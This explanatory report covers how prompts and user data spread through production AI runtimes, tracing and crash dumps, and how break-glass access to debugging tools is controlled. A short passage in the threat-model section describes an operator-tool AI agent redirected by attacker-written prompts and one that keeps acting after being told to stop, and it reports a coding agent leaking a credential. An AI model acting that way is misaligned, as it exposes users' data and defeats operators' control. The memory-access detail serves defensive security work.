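# Break-glass access to debugging and tracing tools in production AI systems

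## What a production AI runtime holds, and what break-glass access is

Break-glass access is an emergency override of a computer system's normal access rules. It gives someone temporary access to data they ordinarily may not see. The system records what they do, and other people review it afterwards. Hospitals have used it for patient records for more than twenty years. Companies that run AI models now need it too, because the tools engineers use to find faults in a running model can also show them what users typed, what the model answered, and the data held in memory in between.

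A production AI runtime is the software and hardware that run a model for real users: the gateway, inference server, GPUs, retrieval store and agent framework. Some companies own all of it. Many others build an application or agent on a model that a provider serves, so their users' words pass through two companies' machines under two sets of rules.

### The path of one request

Suppose a woman asks her health insurer's assistant whether her plan covers a new insulin pump, and the insurer rents its model from a provider. Her message first reaches a gateway, which checks the caller's key, enforces usage limits and forwards the request. The full, readable text needs to stay in the gateway's memory only for seconds, but any copy that the insurer or the provider writes to disk lasts much longer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts and responses, for up to 30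 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain conversation content by default, except with a group of models that includes Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Anthropic may keep content that its safety systems flag for up to two years.

Next, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed table. Anyone with the table can turn the numbers back into text, so this step does not protect the prompt. The numbers go to the inference server, the program that queues requests and runs the model on them. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, describes an API server process that receives and tokenises the request, an engine core process that schedules it, and one worker process for each GPU. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six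 processes, and one eight-GPU arrangement runs 17. Under load, a prompt also waits in the scheduler's waiting queue. An engineer investigating a fault, or a thief, therefore has several places to look for the same prompt.

On the GPUs, the model computes hidden states, which are the numbers for each token at each layer. The next calculation overwrites most of them within a fraction of a second. The KV cache lasts longer. It holds key and value vectors for the tokens already processed so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, and servers often keep it after sending the answer in case another request begins with the same text. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that when a request ends, its blocks of cached vectors join the end of a queue of free blocks with their contents still usable. A block leaves the cache only when it reaches the front of that queue and a new request needs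 the room. Eviction then removes the block's entry and its hash from the index, but the documented steps don't include wiping the memory itself. vLLM also has no timer for evicting blocks, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*. The insulin-pump question might be gone in minutes on a busy server, but on a quiet one it could still be there the next morning.

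Commercial providers publish how long they keep cached prompts, but some of the published times are minimums. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at each reuse, or one hour at a higher price. OpenAI offers minimums of 30 minutes or 12 hours and may keep entries longer. Its data-retention terms allow encrypted key and value tensors to stay on the GPU machine's local storage for at most 24 hours.

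For this question, the model would probably first output a search request. The agent framework, the code that lets a model use tools over several steps, turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. It then searches the retrieval store for passages with similar embeddings. The store holds the insurer's policy documents and perhaps customers' letters, and its contents have no set expiry date. OpenAI, for example, keeps vector stores until the customer deletes them. Next, the model calls a claims-lookup tool with the woman's member number, and her claims history is added to the prompt. If an outside company runs the tool, that company's retention policy governs its copy of the data.

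The agent may also save a note that she has diabetes. Notes and records that an AI agent saves and reads back in later sessions are called agent memory. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer stores these notes, so the insurer decides how long to keep them. Full transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agents remain until the customer deletes them. Finally, the server turns the output tokens back into text and streams the response to her. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main interfaces, keeps the response for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out.

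Eligible customers can negotiate terms that remove much of this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. Zero data retention does not cover the insurer's own logs, retrieval store or agent memory.

### The tools that look inside

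Engineers use several kinds of tools to find out what happened along this path. Logs are time-stamped records that programs write as they run. Metrics are numbers calculated over many requests, such as the response time that 95 per cent of requests stay under. A trace is the record of one request through the system, and each timed step in it is a span. The insulin-pump question would produce one trace with spans for the search, the claims lookup and each call to the model. A profiler measures how much time each function and GPU operation takes. A debugger attaches to a running process and can halt it and read its variables. A memory dump is a file containing a copy of a process's or GPU's memory, made on a crash or on request.

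Debuggers and memory dumps expose content because they display or copy whatever is in memory. For logs and traces, the operator can choose whether to turn on content capture, which records the text of prompts, outputs, tool calls or retrieved documents, as opposed to timings and counts. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from the project behind the most common open standard for traces and metrics, leaves content capture off by default because prompts and tool arguments can hold sensitive data.

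### Why a bad answer is harder to diagnose than a slow query

Debugging has long conflicted with privacy. Database administrators have limited the conflict because they can usually find the cause of a slow query, such as a missing index, a lock, or a bad query plan, without reading the data. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* points out that this approach fails for language models, since finding out why a response was bad usually means reading the prompt and the response.

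For example, the insurer's assistant might wrongly tell the woman that her plan excludes the pump. The request succeeded, took two seconds and used a normal number of tokens, so every metric looks healthy. The search may have returned last year's policy, the claims tool may have returned another member's record, or the model may have used a stale note in agent memory. The timings would be much the same in each case, so an engineer would have to read the content to find the cause.

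OpenObserve sells software for storing such telemetry and so has an interest in making this point, but Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, has reported the same difficulty. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its internal privacy controls then kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, particularly when users had not submitted those interactions as feedback. Anthropic found all three bugs despite these controls.

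Many AI faults show up in metadata and token counts. An answer that stops mid-sentence leaves a finish reason of "length" in its span, and an agent stuck in a loop produces a spike in tokens. Engineers may need to read prompts to diagnose the rest, which are common enough that few operators can refuse every request for access.

### Standing, just-in-time and break-glass access

An operator can grant that look in three ways. Take the on-call engineer who has to find out why the assistant refused the pump.

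If she has standing access, she always has permission to read stored prompts, whether or not she needs it. She can open the trace and read it, just as she could have opened it last week or opened her neighbour's trace.

With just-in-time access, she starts without that permission. On Tuesday afternoon she files a request that identifies the complaint and the trace. Once a colleague or an automatic rule approves it, she can read that trace for the next two hours. This is routine, and she may do it several times a week.

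Break-glass access lets an engineer bypass the normal approval process in an emergency. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant begins showing members each other's claims at three in the morning, when the approval service is down or the only approver is asleep. The on-call engineer invokes the override, gives a reason and immediately gets access to the debugging and tracing tools. The system alerts the security team, records what she does and ends her access after an hour. The next day, someone who was not involved reviews the record.

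Like just-in-time access, break-glass access is temporary and leaves a record. But it is meant for emergencies and overrides the normal rules, which just-in-time access follows. If engineers use the override every day, it has become ordinary access.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) argues that companies often cite emergencies as their reason for keeping standing access, meaning a few powerful accounts that stay open permanently in case of an outage. The paper proposes giving emergency accounts no permissions except the ability to request some. Several people would have to approve, the permission would expire automatically, and its activation would immediately alert the security team. The paper comes from a company that sells in this field. Its leading example is an attack on Microsoft in which the intruder got in through an old test account that had gathered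 elevated privileges over the years. The attack is a good reason to distrust standing access, but it provides little evidence about emergency accounts, since the test account was not one. Apple goes further than the paper, having criticised break-glass interfaces as such and built AI servers without them.

### The hospital precedent

The name refers to the glass pane in front of a fire extinguisher or a hospital crash cart (a trolley of resuscitation equipment). Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman explain the analogy in a paper on networked medical devices. Anyone can break the glass, but the damage is visible afterwards.

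Early medical writing applied the term to two different problems. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, which represents three trade associations of medical-equipment makers, deals with operators who are authorized to use a machine but cannot log in because the system cannot confirm who they are. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006), by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, deals with users who can log in but lack a permission they need. AI operators face both problems. An outage can take down the sign-in service along with everything else, and even when sign-in works, a privacy rule can block the prompt an operator needs to read.

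Ferreira and colleagues designed their override for a records system that more than 500 doctors used daily at a university hospital in Porto. Doctors could see most patient information but not the most sensitive, such as HIV results. A doctor who asks for a blocked record gets a warning that she may proceed and that the system will record everything she does. The screen then freezes until she backs out or picks a reason. If she goes ahead, the system looks up her superior in the hospital's hierarchy and notifies them. The override was meant to replace a custom in which staff walked into the records room, read what they liked, and were caught only if someone happened to see them. The hospital had not fully deployed the design when the paper appeared, and Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers might receive too many notifications to bother checking them.

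The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*), but does not specify what those procedures should be. It also requires a unique identity for every user. Automatic logoff is only "addressable", which means an organisation can justify an alternative. A separate standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in any system holding such data. The insurer with the insulin-pump assistant must therefore plan for emergency access and keep a record of who used it. According to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the rule will not be rewritten before July 2027.

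Many hospitals now use the same mechanism for a more routine purpose, mainly to deter staff from looking at colleagues' records out of curiosity. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes organisations that apply it to the records of their own employees and employees' families, who are often patients there. To open such a record, a colleague outside the care team must enter additional authentication information and a specific business reason, and compliance staff monitor each access.

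### Who might misuse the access

In this report, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose credentials someone else is using. The nosy colleague is one kind of insider. An AI operator has to plan for several others, and a control that stops one kind may not stop another.

A careless engineer, meaning no harm, might turn on content capture during an incident and forget to turn it off, or paste a customer's prompt into a ticket that the whole company can read. Such mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Bistolfi and colleagues cite a misconfiguration at Toyota that left data publicly accessible for nearly a decade. A safe proxy gives engineers fewer chances to make these mistakes. It is a service that runs approved commands on a production machine for an engineer, so the engineer never logs in to the machine.

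A curious or malicious engineer misuses access deliberately, for example to look up an ex-partner's conversations or copy prompts to sell. Multi-party authorisation, which requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect, makes this harder unless that person is colluding. To guard against collusion, an operator needs controls that no pair of employees can waive. One building block is attestation, a statement signed by a machine's hardware of what software it is running and in what mode, which lets an outsider check the machine without relying on the staff's word.

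An outsider with stolen credentials looks like an employee to the system. In the attack on customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, the thieves used passwords harvested by malware to log in to accounts that had no second login factor. According to Bistolfi and colleagues, they then listed the tables, selected the contents and copied out terabytes without needing further privileges. Limits on egress (data leaving a protected system) matter most here because the login raises no alarm.

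The newest candidate is an AI agent with operator tools. A company might let one read logs, query traces and restart servers at night so that the on-call engineer can sleep. The agent then holds credentials, works faster than any reviewer, and reads users' prompts as it investigates, including any that an attacker wrote to redirect it. There is little published evidence on this danger. The closest is OpenAI's concern about agents on long tasks, such as a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

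The insurer and its provider both need to know what each tool can expose, how an engineer gets access to it, and who can refuse that access. They also need to know what prevents misuse once the tool is open, or at least reveals it.

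## How logs and traces copy prompts, tool calls and agent memory

A log or trace can hold a user's words for months after the inference server has finished processing them. The code that writes these records, called instrumentation, runs inside the application, where the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results are still readable text, so it can copy any of them into the record.

### How instrumentation makes a span

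Most instrumentation works by wrapping function calls. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a logging tool for agents that needs no changes to the agent's own code. When the program starts, the tool replaces each of the agent's public functions (the ones that search, call the model and so on) with a wrapper that takes the same inputs. Every later call then goes through the wrapper:

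1. The wrapper creates an ID for the span and attaches the ID of the trace it belongs to.
2. It records a start event with the function's name and a summary of the inputs.
3. It runs the original function.
4. If the function succeeds, the wrapper records how long it took and a summary of the result. If it fails, the wrapper records the text of the error.
5. It hands the result or the error back, so the agent behaves as it did before.

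AgentTrace handles model calls as a special case, recording the raw prompt, the answer, and any reasoning the model separates from its answer. It also patches common libraries for web requests, databases and caches, which adds spans containing data such as web addresses and query text.

Finished spans stay in the application's memory until an exporter sends them in a batch. They usually go to a collector, a separate program that gathers spans from many machines and can drop or edit fields. The collector forwards what remains to one or more backends, the databases that engineers search through a dashboard. AgentTrace also writes many events to a local file, and it falls back on that file when the export fails. An outage at the backend can therefore leave prompts on the disks of application servers, where few people would think to look.

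### The fields that hold text

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardises the names of the fields, so that a dashboard from one company can read spans from another company's library. The conventions are still in development and the names may change. Eight fields can hold text from the application or its users:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The operator's instructions to the model, where the application sends them separately from the chat |
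| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The chat history sent to the model, including earlier answers and tool results |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's answer, or its request to use a tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The descriptions of the tools the model may use |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the model passed to a tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | The search query |
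| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The documents found: at least an ID and a relevance score for each, and the text if the instrumentation adds it |

All eight are opt-in. The conventions have no separate operation for agent memory, so a saved note may appear in the system instructions, the messages or the result of a memory tool, depending on the framework. Some products do label memory. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected agent traces with Langfuse, an open-source tracing product, and found memory spans among them.

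OpenTelemetry gives developers three ways to handle the text. They can leave it out, which is the default. They can record it on the spans, which suits test systems, or production systems whose trace storage meets the applicable privacy rules. Or they can store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data, because the operator can then show engineers the timings without the text.

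With separate storage, however, a small piece of the operator's own code, called a hook, uploads the text. Under the conventions, the hook should run regardless of the content-capture settings and whether or not the service keeps the trace. Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in a hundred. Such a service could have content capture switched off and still upload the text of every request.

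### One question about a medical letter

The insurer's member, who still wants an insulin pump, asks the assistant whether a two-page letter from her consultant meets the conditions for cover. The consultant has sent the letter to the insurer, and it is now in the retrieval store. The agent framework loads the saved note about her diabetes into the system instructions and searches the store, which returns the letter. The framework then calls the model with the note, the question and the letter. The model returns a request for a claims lookup. The framework runs the lookup and calls the model again, and the model returns an answer that quotes a sentence from the letter.

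The trace has four spans:

| Span | Recorded with content capture off | Added with content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Store name `member_letters`; 0.2 seconds | The search query and the letter |
| First model call | Model name; 1,480 tokens in, 38 out; stopped to use a tool; 1.9 seconds | The saved note, her question and the letter; the model's request for a claims lookup |
| Tool call | Tool name `claims_lookup`; 0.4 seconds | Her member number and her claims history |
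| Second model call | Model name; 1,702 tokens in, 120 out; finished normally; 3.1 seconds | The saved note, her question, the letter, the lookup request and her claims history; the answer |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, which show the same traces with capture off and on. In one example, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model calls a weather tool. The input to the second model call contains the question and the tool request again, followed by the tool's result. The application resends this history because the model needs it to continue, and the instrumentation records each call's full input.

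With capture on, then, this one trace contains the whole letter three times: once in the retrieval span (if the instrumentation records document text) and once in each model call. How many copies exist altogether depends on where the trace goes. Suppose the provider logs both model calls, the collector sends each trace to the insurer's own store and to an outside tracing vendor, and the insurer backs up its databases every night. The next morning the count is:

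| Place | Copies with capture off | Copies with capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's retrieval store | 1 | 1 |
| Backup of the retrieval store | 1 | 1 |
| Provider's logs of the two model calls | 2 | 2 |
| Insurer's trace store | 0 | 3 |
| Backup of the trace store | 0 | 3 |
| Outside tracing vendor | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **13** |

The count excludes the vendor's own backups, short-lived copies in memory, and fragments such as the sentence quoted in the answer. If the member asks the insurer to delete her letter and a clerk removes it from the retrieval store, twelve copies remain. Nine of them are in copies of the trace, which are filed under a trace ID unrelated to the letter's name.

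Longer runs produce more copies. If the agent calls the model *n* times after finding the letter and keeps the letter in the history, a single trace store ends up with *n* + 1 copies. The total amount of text grows faster than the number of copies. If each call adds *t* tokens to the history, the spans together hold *t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *tn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. An agent that makes 20 calls and adds 500 tokens each time produces a conversation of 10,000 tokens and a trace of 105,000.

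Real traces are often much bigger than the four spans here. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-agent applications, and a typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans. One representative case had 64. One raw span was 13,802 characters long, nearly all of it the text of a book chapter that the agents had just written. That span covered a whole stage of the work, so the records of the model calls inside that stage probably already contained much of the same text.

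### What metadata gives away

Turning content capture off removes the letter from the trace, but an engineer could still learn a fair amount from the middle column of the four-span table. The trace shows that someone searched a store of members' letters and then looked up a claims history. If the framework keeps a conversation ID, the span includes it, which links the request to the rest of the conversation. Operators often add a user ID so that support staff can find the trace behind a complaint. Tool names and descriptions are not opt-in fields, and a tool name like `book_oncology_scan` would reveal a lot about anyone whose trace included it.

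Anyone who can see token counts can estimate the size of a tool's reply. In the Paris example, the first call took in 47 tokens and produced 17, and the second took in 97, so the weather tool's reply was roughly 97 − 47 − 17 = 33 tokens, including formatting. The same subtraction on the insurer's trace gives 184 tokens for the claims history. The count would be much lower for a member who had never made a claim, so it can be enough to distinguish people with claims from people without. The estimate is less exact when the model's output includes reasoning that the application does not send back.

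The timing of requests can also reveal something about a user, even without their text. An example is a series of requests at four in the morning to an assistant that answers questions about mental-health cover.

tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak*, a blog post by a practitioner, classes tool names, token counts and timings as safe to send to any tracing backend. It recommends replacing user and session IDs with a salted hash, a scrambled value that outsiders can't easily reverse. That is sound for timings on their own. It seems too generous for tool names, and a hashed ID still ties together everything one person did, which may be enough to identify them.

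Metadata can't show what the consultant wrote, but it is often enough to find a fault. Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced ten types of fault into their applications. A failed tool left an error status on its span, and a slow tool showed up as a delay of about 15 seconds. Corrupted tool output and a bypassed safety check were harder to spot because this required comparing or judging the content. Even when traces included filtered inputs and outputs, the strongest model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in only 24.8 per cent of them.

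### Copies that bypass the setting

Content capture is a setting in the instrumentation library, and text reaches logs by several routes that the setting doesn't cover.

Copies in error messages are the easiest to miss. A program that can't read a date in the consultant's letter may raise an error that quotes the line it failed on. AgentTrace's wrapper summarises inputs and results but logs the error text unchanged. OpenTelemetry's `error.type` field is safer because it holds only a class of error, such as `timeout`, but the application's ordinary logs will usually contain the full message. The automatic patches to web and database libraries cause a similar problem. If the claims tool puts the member number in a web address, the number is copied into a span with the address.

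Gateways and other proxies can also log the body of each request, which for a model call contains the whole prompt. An engineer debugging a malformed request might turn this on for ten minutes. In that time the proxy writes prompts to its log file, and another program copies the file to the company's central log store. Turning the option off stops new entries but leaves the old ones in the central store until their normal deletion date, which may be a year away.

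Some prompts contain passwords or access keys, because people paste in whatever they are working on. Anyone who can read the trace can use those credentials. tianpan.co describes an unnamed company whose engineer set up an outside tracing service during a hackathon. The service received every prompt and response in full and kept them for 400 days, with no data-processing agreement. These prompts and responses included medical summaries, payment-system keys that support staff had pasted in by accident, and a confidential memo about an acquisition. The account can't be verified because the company is unnamed, but each step in it would be ordinary for an engineer.

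The same post reports that the hosted version of LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, keeps ordinary traces for 14 days and traces with feedback attached for 400 days. So when the member clicks thumbs-down on a wrong answer about her pump, her letter may stay in the trace store for more than a year, even with zero data retention at the model provider.

Teams tend to give every engineer a login to the tracing dashboard because everyone debugs. This gives them all standing access to users' prompts, even if nobody decided to grant it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41487 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Langfuse versions from 3.68.0 until the fix in 3.167.0 had a flaw in their role checks that let an ordinary project member misdirect the stored key for the company's model provider. Arize Phoenix, another open-source tracing tool, did not turn on authentication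 by default for copies reachable over a network until October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*.

### Exposed log and trace stores

The best-documented exposure involves DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined DeepSeek's public-facing systems and found about 30 subdomains. Two addresses had unusual network ports open, which led to a database running ClickHouse, software commonly used to store logs. The database required no password and gave any visitor full control.

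One table, `log_stream`, had more than a million entries dating from 6 January 2025. Its columns included `span_name`, which referred to DeepSeek's internal interfaces, and `string.values`, which held plain-text logs with chat history and API keys. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The number of users affected is unknown, because log entries don't correspond one-to-one with conversations and Wiz only listed what was there. Wiz's account also doesn't establish whether anyone else had accessed the database first, though its researchers found it within minutes and an attacker could have done the same.

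Together AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, leaked customer prompts that it had saved for testing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples from requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and put them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to a public code project, and an outsider used it to download the samples. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. Five of those secrets were decoys that security researchers had planted. Together AI says it had authorised the collection. The copied prompts were outside the tracing system, so no content-capture setting would have applied to them.

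Tracing vendors are attractive targets because each holds data from many companies. LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain*. Miggo found a flaw in LangSmith that could have let an attacker take over the account of a logged-in user who visited a malicious page. The attacker could then have read tool inputs and outputs, including customer records and database queries. Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025, and LangChain, which makes LangSmith, fixed it that month. In January, LangChain said it had no evidence of exploitation. A second flaw, in LangSmith's client libraries, could send trace data to an outsider's server. Its entry in the OSV vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-25528* (2026), rates it medium, at 5.8 out of 10.

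SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust, a rival tracing platform, discovered on 4 May 2026 that hackers had broken into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and compromised keys for customers' model providers. The article reports the loss of keys, not the full contents of customers' traces, but the breach shows that a tracing vendor may hold credentials as well as text.

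*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the first large-scale test of whether prompts leak after they leave the customer. A team at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets. Whenever someone tried to use one of the secrets, the team knew that a prompt had leaked. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the dates as July to November 2026 and lists the secrets as access keys, passwords, host names and web addresses that existed nowhere else. The team found intruders at three or more providers, none of which had known about them, and resellers that were reading the prompts they passed along. Some prompts leaked even though the request had asked for zero data retention.

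OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, dropped three of them and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). A secret planted in a prompt can show that someone has read the prompt, but not whether they read it in a log, in a trace or on the live server.

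An intruder may be able to read both stored and live data. On 8 November 2026, someone broke into an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts models and agents. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, and that logs exposed two customers' API keys. The intruder could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, without using logs.

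## What debuggers, profilers and crash dumps expose in memory

Encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but an ordinary inference server must hold the prompt unencrypted in memory while answering it. Anyone who can read that memory can therefore recover the prompt, even if the company keeps prompts out of its logs and traces.

These tools can also expose other people's prompts. A GPU works far more efficiently on many requests at once, so inference servers process them in batches, and one process may hold text from dozens of unconnected people. For example, if a malformed image from a recipe app user crashes the provider's server, the crash file may contain a medical consultant's letter from a woman who was asking her insurer about an insulin pump, just because her request was in the same batch. Unlike a trace store, which can show an engineer one request and withhold the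 rest, a memory dump is not divided by request.

### What each part of the server holds

vLLM spreads its work over several processes, so what an engineer can see depends on which one she opens:

| Part of the server | What its memory holds |
|---|---|
| API server process | The text of current requests and answers; callers' access keys; the decryption key for network connections, if the server handles encryption itself |
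| Engine core process | Token lists for running and waiting requests |
| GPU worker processes | Token lists for the current batch; any credentials in the process's settings |
| GPU memory | The model's weights, the KV cache, and hidden states for the current step |

Programs usually mark memory as free without erasing it, so a dump can also contain fragments of requests that finished earlier. The credentials may do more damage than the prompts, because a stolen key to the retrieval store exposes every letter in it rather than a single conversation.

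### How many conversations fit in a KV cache

The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design:

KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer has several KV heads, each head stores one key vector and one value vector per token, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each vector. For a model with 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers, the calculation is:

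2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

A 1,000-token prompt therefore leaves about 131 MB of cache in memory. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cache is about 33,000 times the size of the prompt's text.

In the insurer's trace, the second model call took in 1,702 tokens and produced 120, which together take up about 239 MB of cache. A GPU with 50 GB left for the cache after loading the weights can hold 209 conversations of that length. Many of those conversations may already have ended, since cached blocks outlast the requests that produced them.

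As plain text, the same 209 conversations would take up about 1.5 MB, small enough to attach to an email. A rule that blocks large transfers would probably stop someone from copying the whole GPU cache, but would miss the text in the API server's memory.

The formula needs adjusting for systems that use one-byte numbers, which halve the result, and for models that compress their keys and values. Servers that split a model across several GPUs often give each GPU some of the heads, so each GPU holds part of every conversation. People can't read the vectors directly, but someone who also has the model may be able to reconstruct text from them.

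### Attaching to a process on Linux

Most inference servers run on Linux, where debuggers attach through the `ptrace` system call. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* describes two other ways to read another process's memory: a special file under `/proc` and a system call that copies memory between processes. Linux requires similar permissions for all three.

Traditionally, a process may attach to any other process running under the same user account. The Linux kernel's *Yama* documentation gives the example of an attacker who takes over a chat program and uses it to extract credentials from the same person's browser. On an inference machine, a compromised log-shipping program could read prompts the same way if it ran under the server's account.

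Yama is a security module that tightens this rule. Its `ptrace_scope` setting has four levels:

| Level | Who may attach |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same user account, unless the target has marked itself as off limits |
| 1 | A parent process to its own descendants, a debugger that the target has named, or an administrator |
| 2 | Only a process with the `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` privilege, which administrators normally have |
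| 3 | Nobody, and no one can lower the level until the machine restarts |

Level 2 would stop the compromised helper but not an administrator, who can also use the same privilege to lower the setting. Level 3 also stops the administrator's debugger, so an operator who chooses it gives up one form of break-glass access. Nobody can attach a debugger to a server that has hung, and restarting the machine to change the level would destroy the evidence. Even at level 3, an administrator could still install altered server software, and hardware debug modes work below the operating system.

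Individual programs can protect themselves too. `ssh-agent`, which holds login keys, marks itself as not "dumpable", so other processes under the same account can't attach to it. The same mark normally stops Linux from writing a core dump of the process.

### Python's remote debugging interface

vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference server, are written largely in Python. Since version 3.14, Python has had an official way to run new code inside a live process. Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic (2024), in *PEP 768*, the design proposal for the feature, explain that earlier tools forced code into the process at arbitrary moments. If the process happened to be allocating memory at the time, it could crash.

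Under the new design, the debugger writes a request into the process's memory, giving the location of a script file. Python checks for requests only at points where its internal data are consistent. Before running the script, it raises an audit event, and an administrator can install a hook that records the event or blocks the script. The script runs with the same access as the server's own code, so it could read the request queue, the settings and any keys in that process.

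Operators can turn off Python's remote debugging interface by setting an environment variable (`PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG`), using a start-up option, or building Python without it. According to Python's documentation, none of these affects ptrace or `/proc`. An engineer with permission to attach could still read the same memory with GDB, the standard Linux debugger.

Python's developers use that fact to argue that the interface creates no new security hole. Galindo Salgado (2026) set out the argument in *Add threat model to remote debugging docs*, after automated scanners had produced a run of spurious vulnerability reports. The argument is right about permissions but leaves out the skill that attaching to a process used to require. *PEP 768* gives the expertise required as the main reason so few Python tools could attach to running processes. With the new interface, a curious engineer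 who already has the permission needs only a short script.

An operator who disables the Python interface but leaves ptrace open may also push engineers towards tools such as GDB, which leave less of a record. The audit hook can record each script, but reading memory with GDB doesn't trigger it.

### Debug containers in Kubernetes

Many operators use Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers grouped into pods. For security, they often strip shells and debugging tools from production containers. The `kubectl debug` command can make these tools available by adding a temporary "ephemeral container" to a running pod. *KEP-277* (2019), the Kubernetes design document for this feature, includes an example in which an engineer uses an ephemeral container to attach GDB to a live program.

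A default installation allows all of this. Administrators can restrict who may add ephemeral containers, or install an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects changes to pods. An admission controller written before ephemeral containers existed may not check them.

The new container can see more if it shares a process namespace with the container under investigation. It can then see passwords that the operator passed as command arguments or environment variables, according to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*. For an inference server, those variables might include the key to the retrieval store. The new container can also reach the other container's files, which only ordinary Unix permissions protect.

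What a debugging container can access also depends on its security profile. Kubernetes' *Debug Running Pods* lists profiles that range from "restricted" to "sysadmin", which gives the container full administrator powers. According to comments in a copy of the `kubectl` source code hosted by NetApp, the "baseline" profile removes the ptrace privilege that the "general" profile can include. An engineer can also open a debugging container on the machine itself. From there, the engineer can see processes from every pod on the machine, and the machine's main file system is mounted in a folder.

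Ephemeral containers are also hard to close, so a debugging session can continue after its approval expires. If the engineer's connection drops, her shell keeps running. Kubernetes has no command to stop or remove only that container, so it lasts until its program exits or someone deletes the pod.

The session may also leave a copy of what she saw. In a terminal session published by Percona, a database company, `kubectl` displays a notice that the container logs will record all commands and output, including credentials. These logs help an auditor, but they also include any prompt she displays.

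### Core dumps and GPU dumps

Linux can write memory from a crashing process to a file called a core dump, which lasts longer than a debugging session. One setting limits the size of these files, and another, `core_pattern`, controls where they go.

Crash dumps are often copied off the machine that produced them. *Crash Dumps Archiving*, from Google's Dart programming language project, describes a test system that removes the size limit on dumps and uploads some of them to shared storage. This is reasonable for tests, which needn't involve real users, but a production inference server set up the same way would upload users' prompts.

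GPUs have their own crash dumps, which are off by default. When an operator turns them on, they include all the memory the dump tool can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. That can include the KV cache and the model's weights as well as the data that caused the fault. In *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from the vLLM project, Kaichao You says a full dump for a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and recommends settings that leave out the contents of GPU memory.

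The smaller dump file is often sufficient for debugging. In one vLLM bug, the ordinary error message pointed to the wrong part of the program, but a dump identified the GPU function that had failed. The developers could fix the bug without knowing what any user had typed, because the fault lay in an assumption about the model's dimensions.

By default, when a GPU error triggers a dump, NVIDIA's software also aborts the CPU process that was using the GPU, and Linux may then write a core dump of that process. In vLLM this would be the GPU worker, which holds the current batch's token lists. An operator who excludes GPU memory from the dump could therefore still save the prompts as tokens, which offer no protection.

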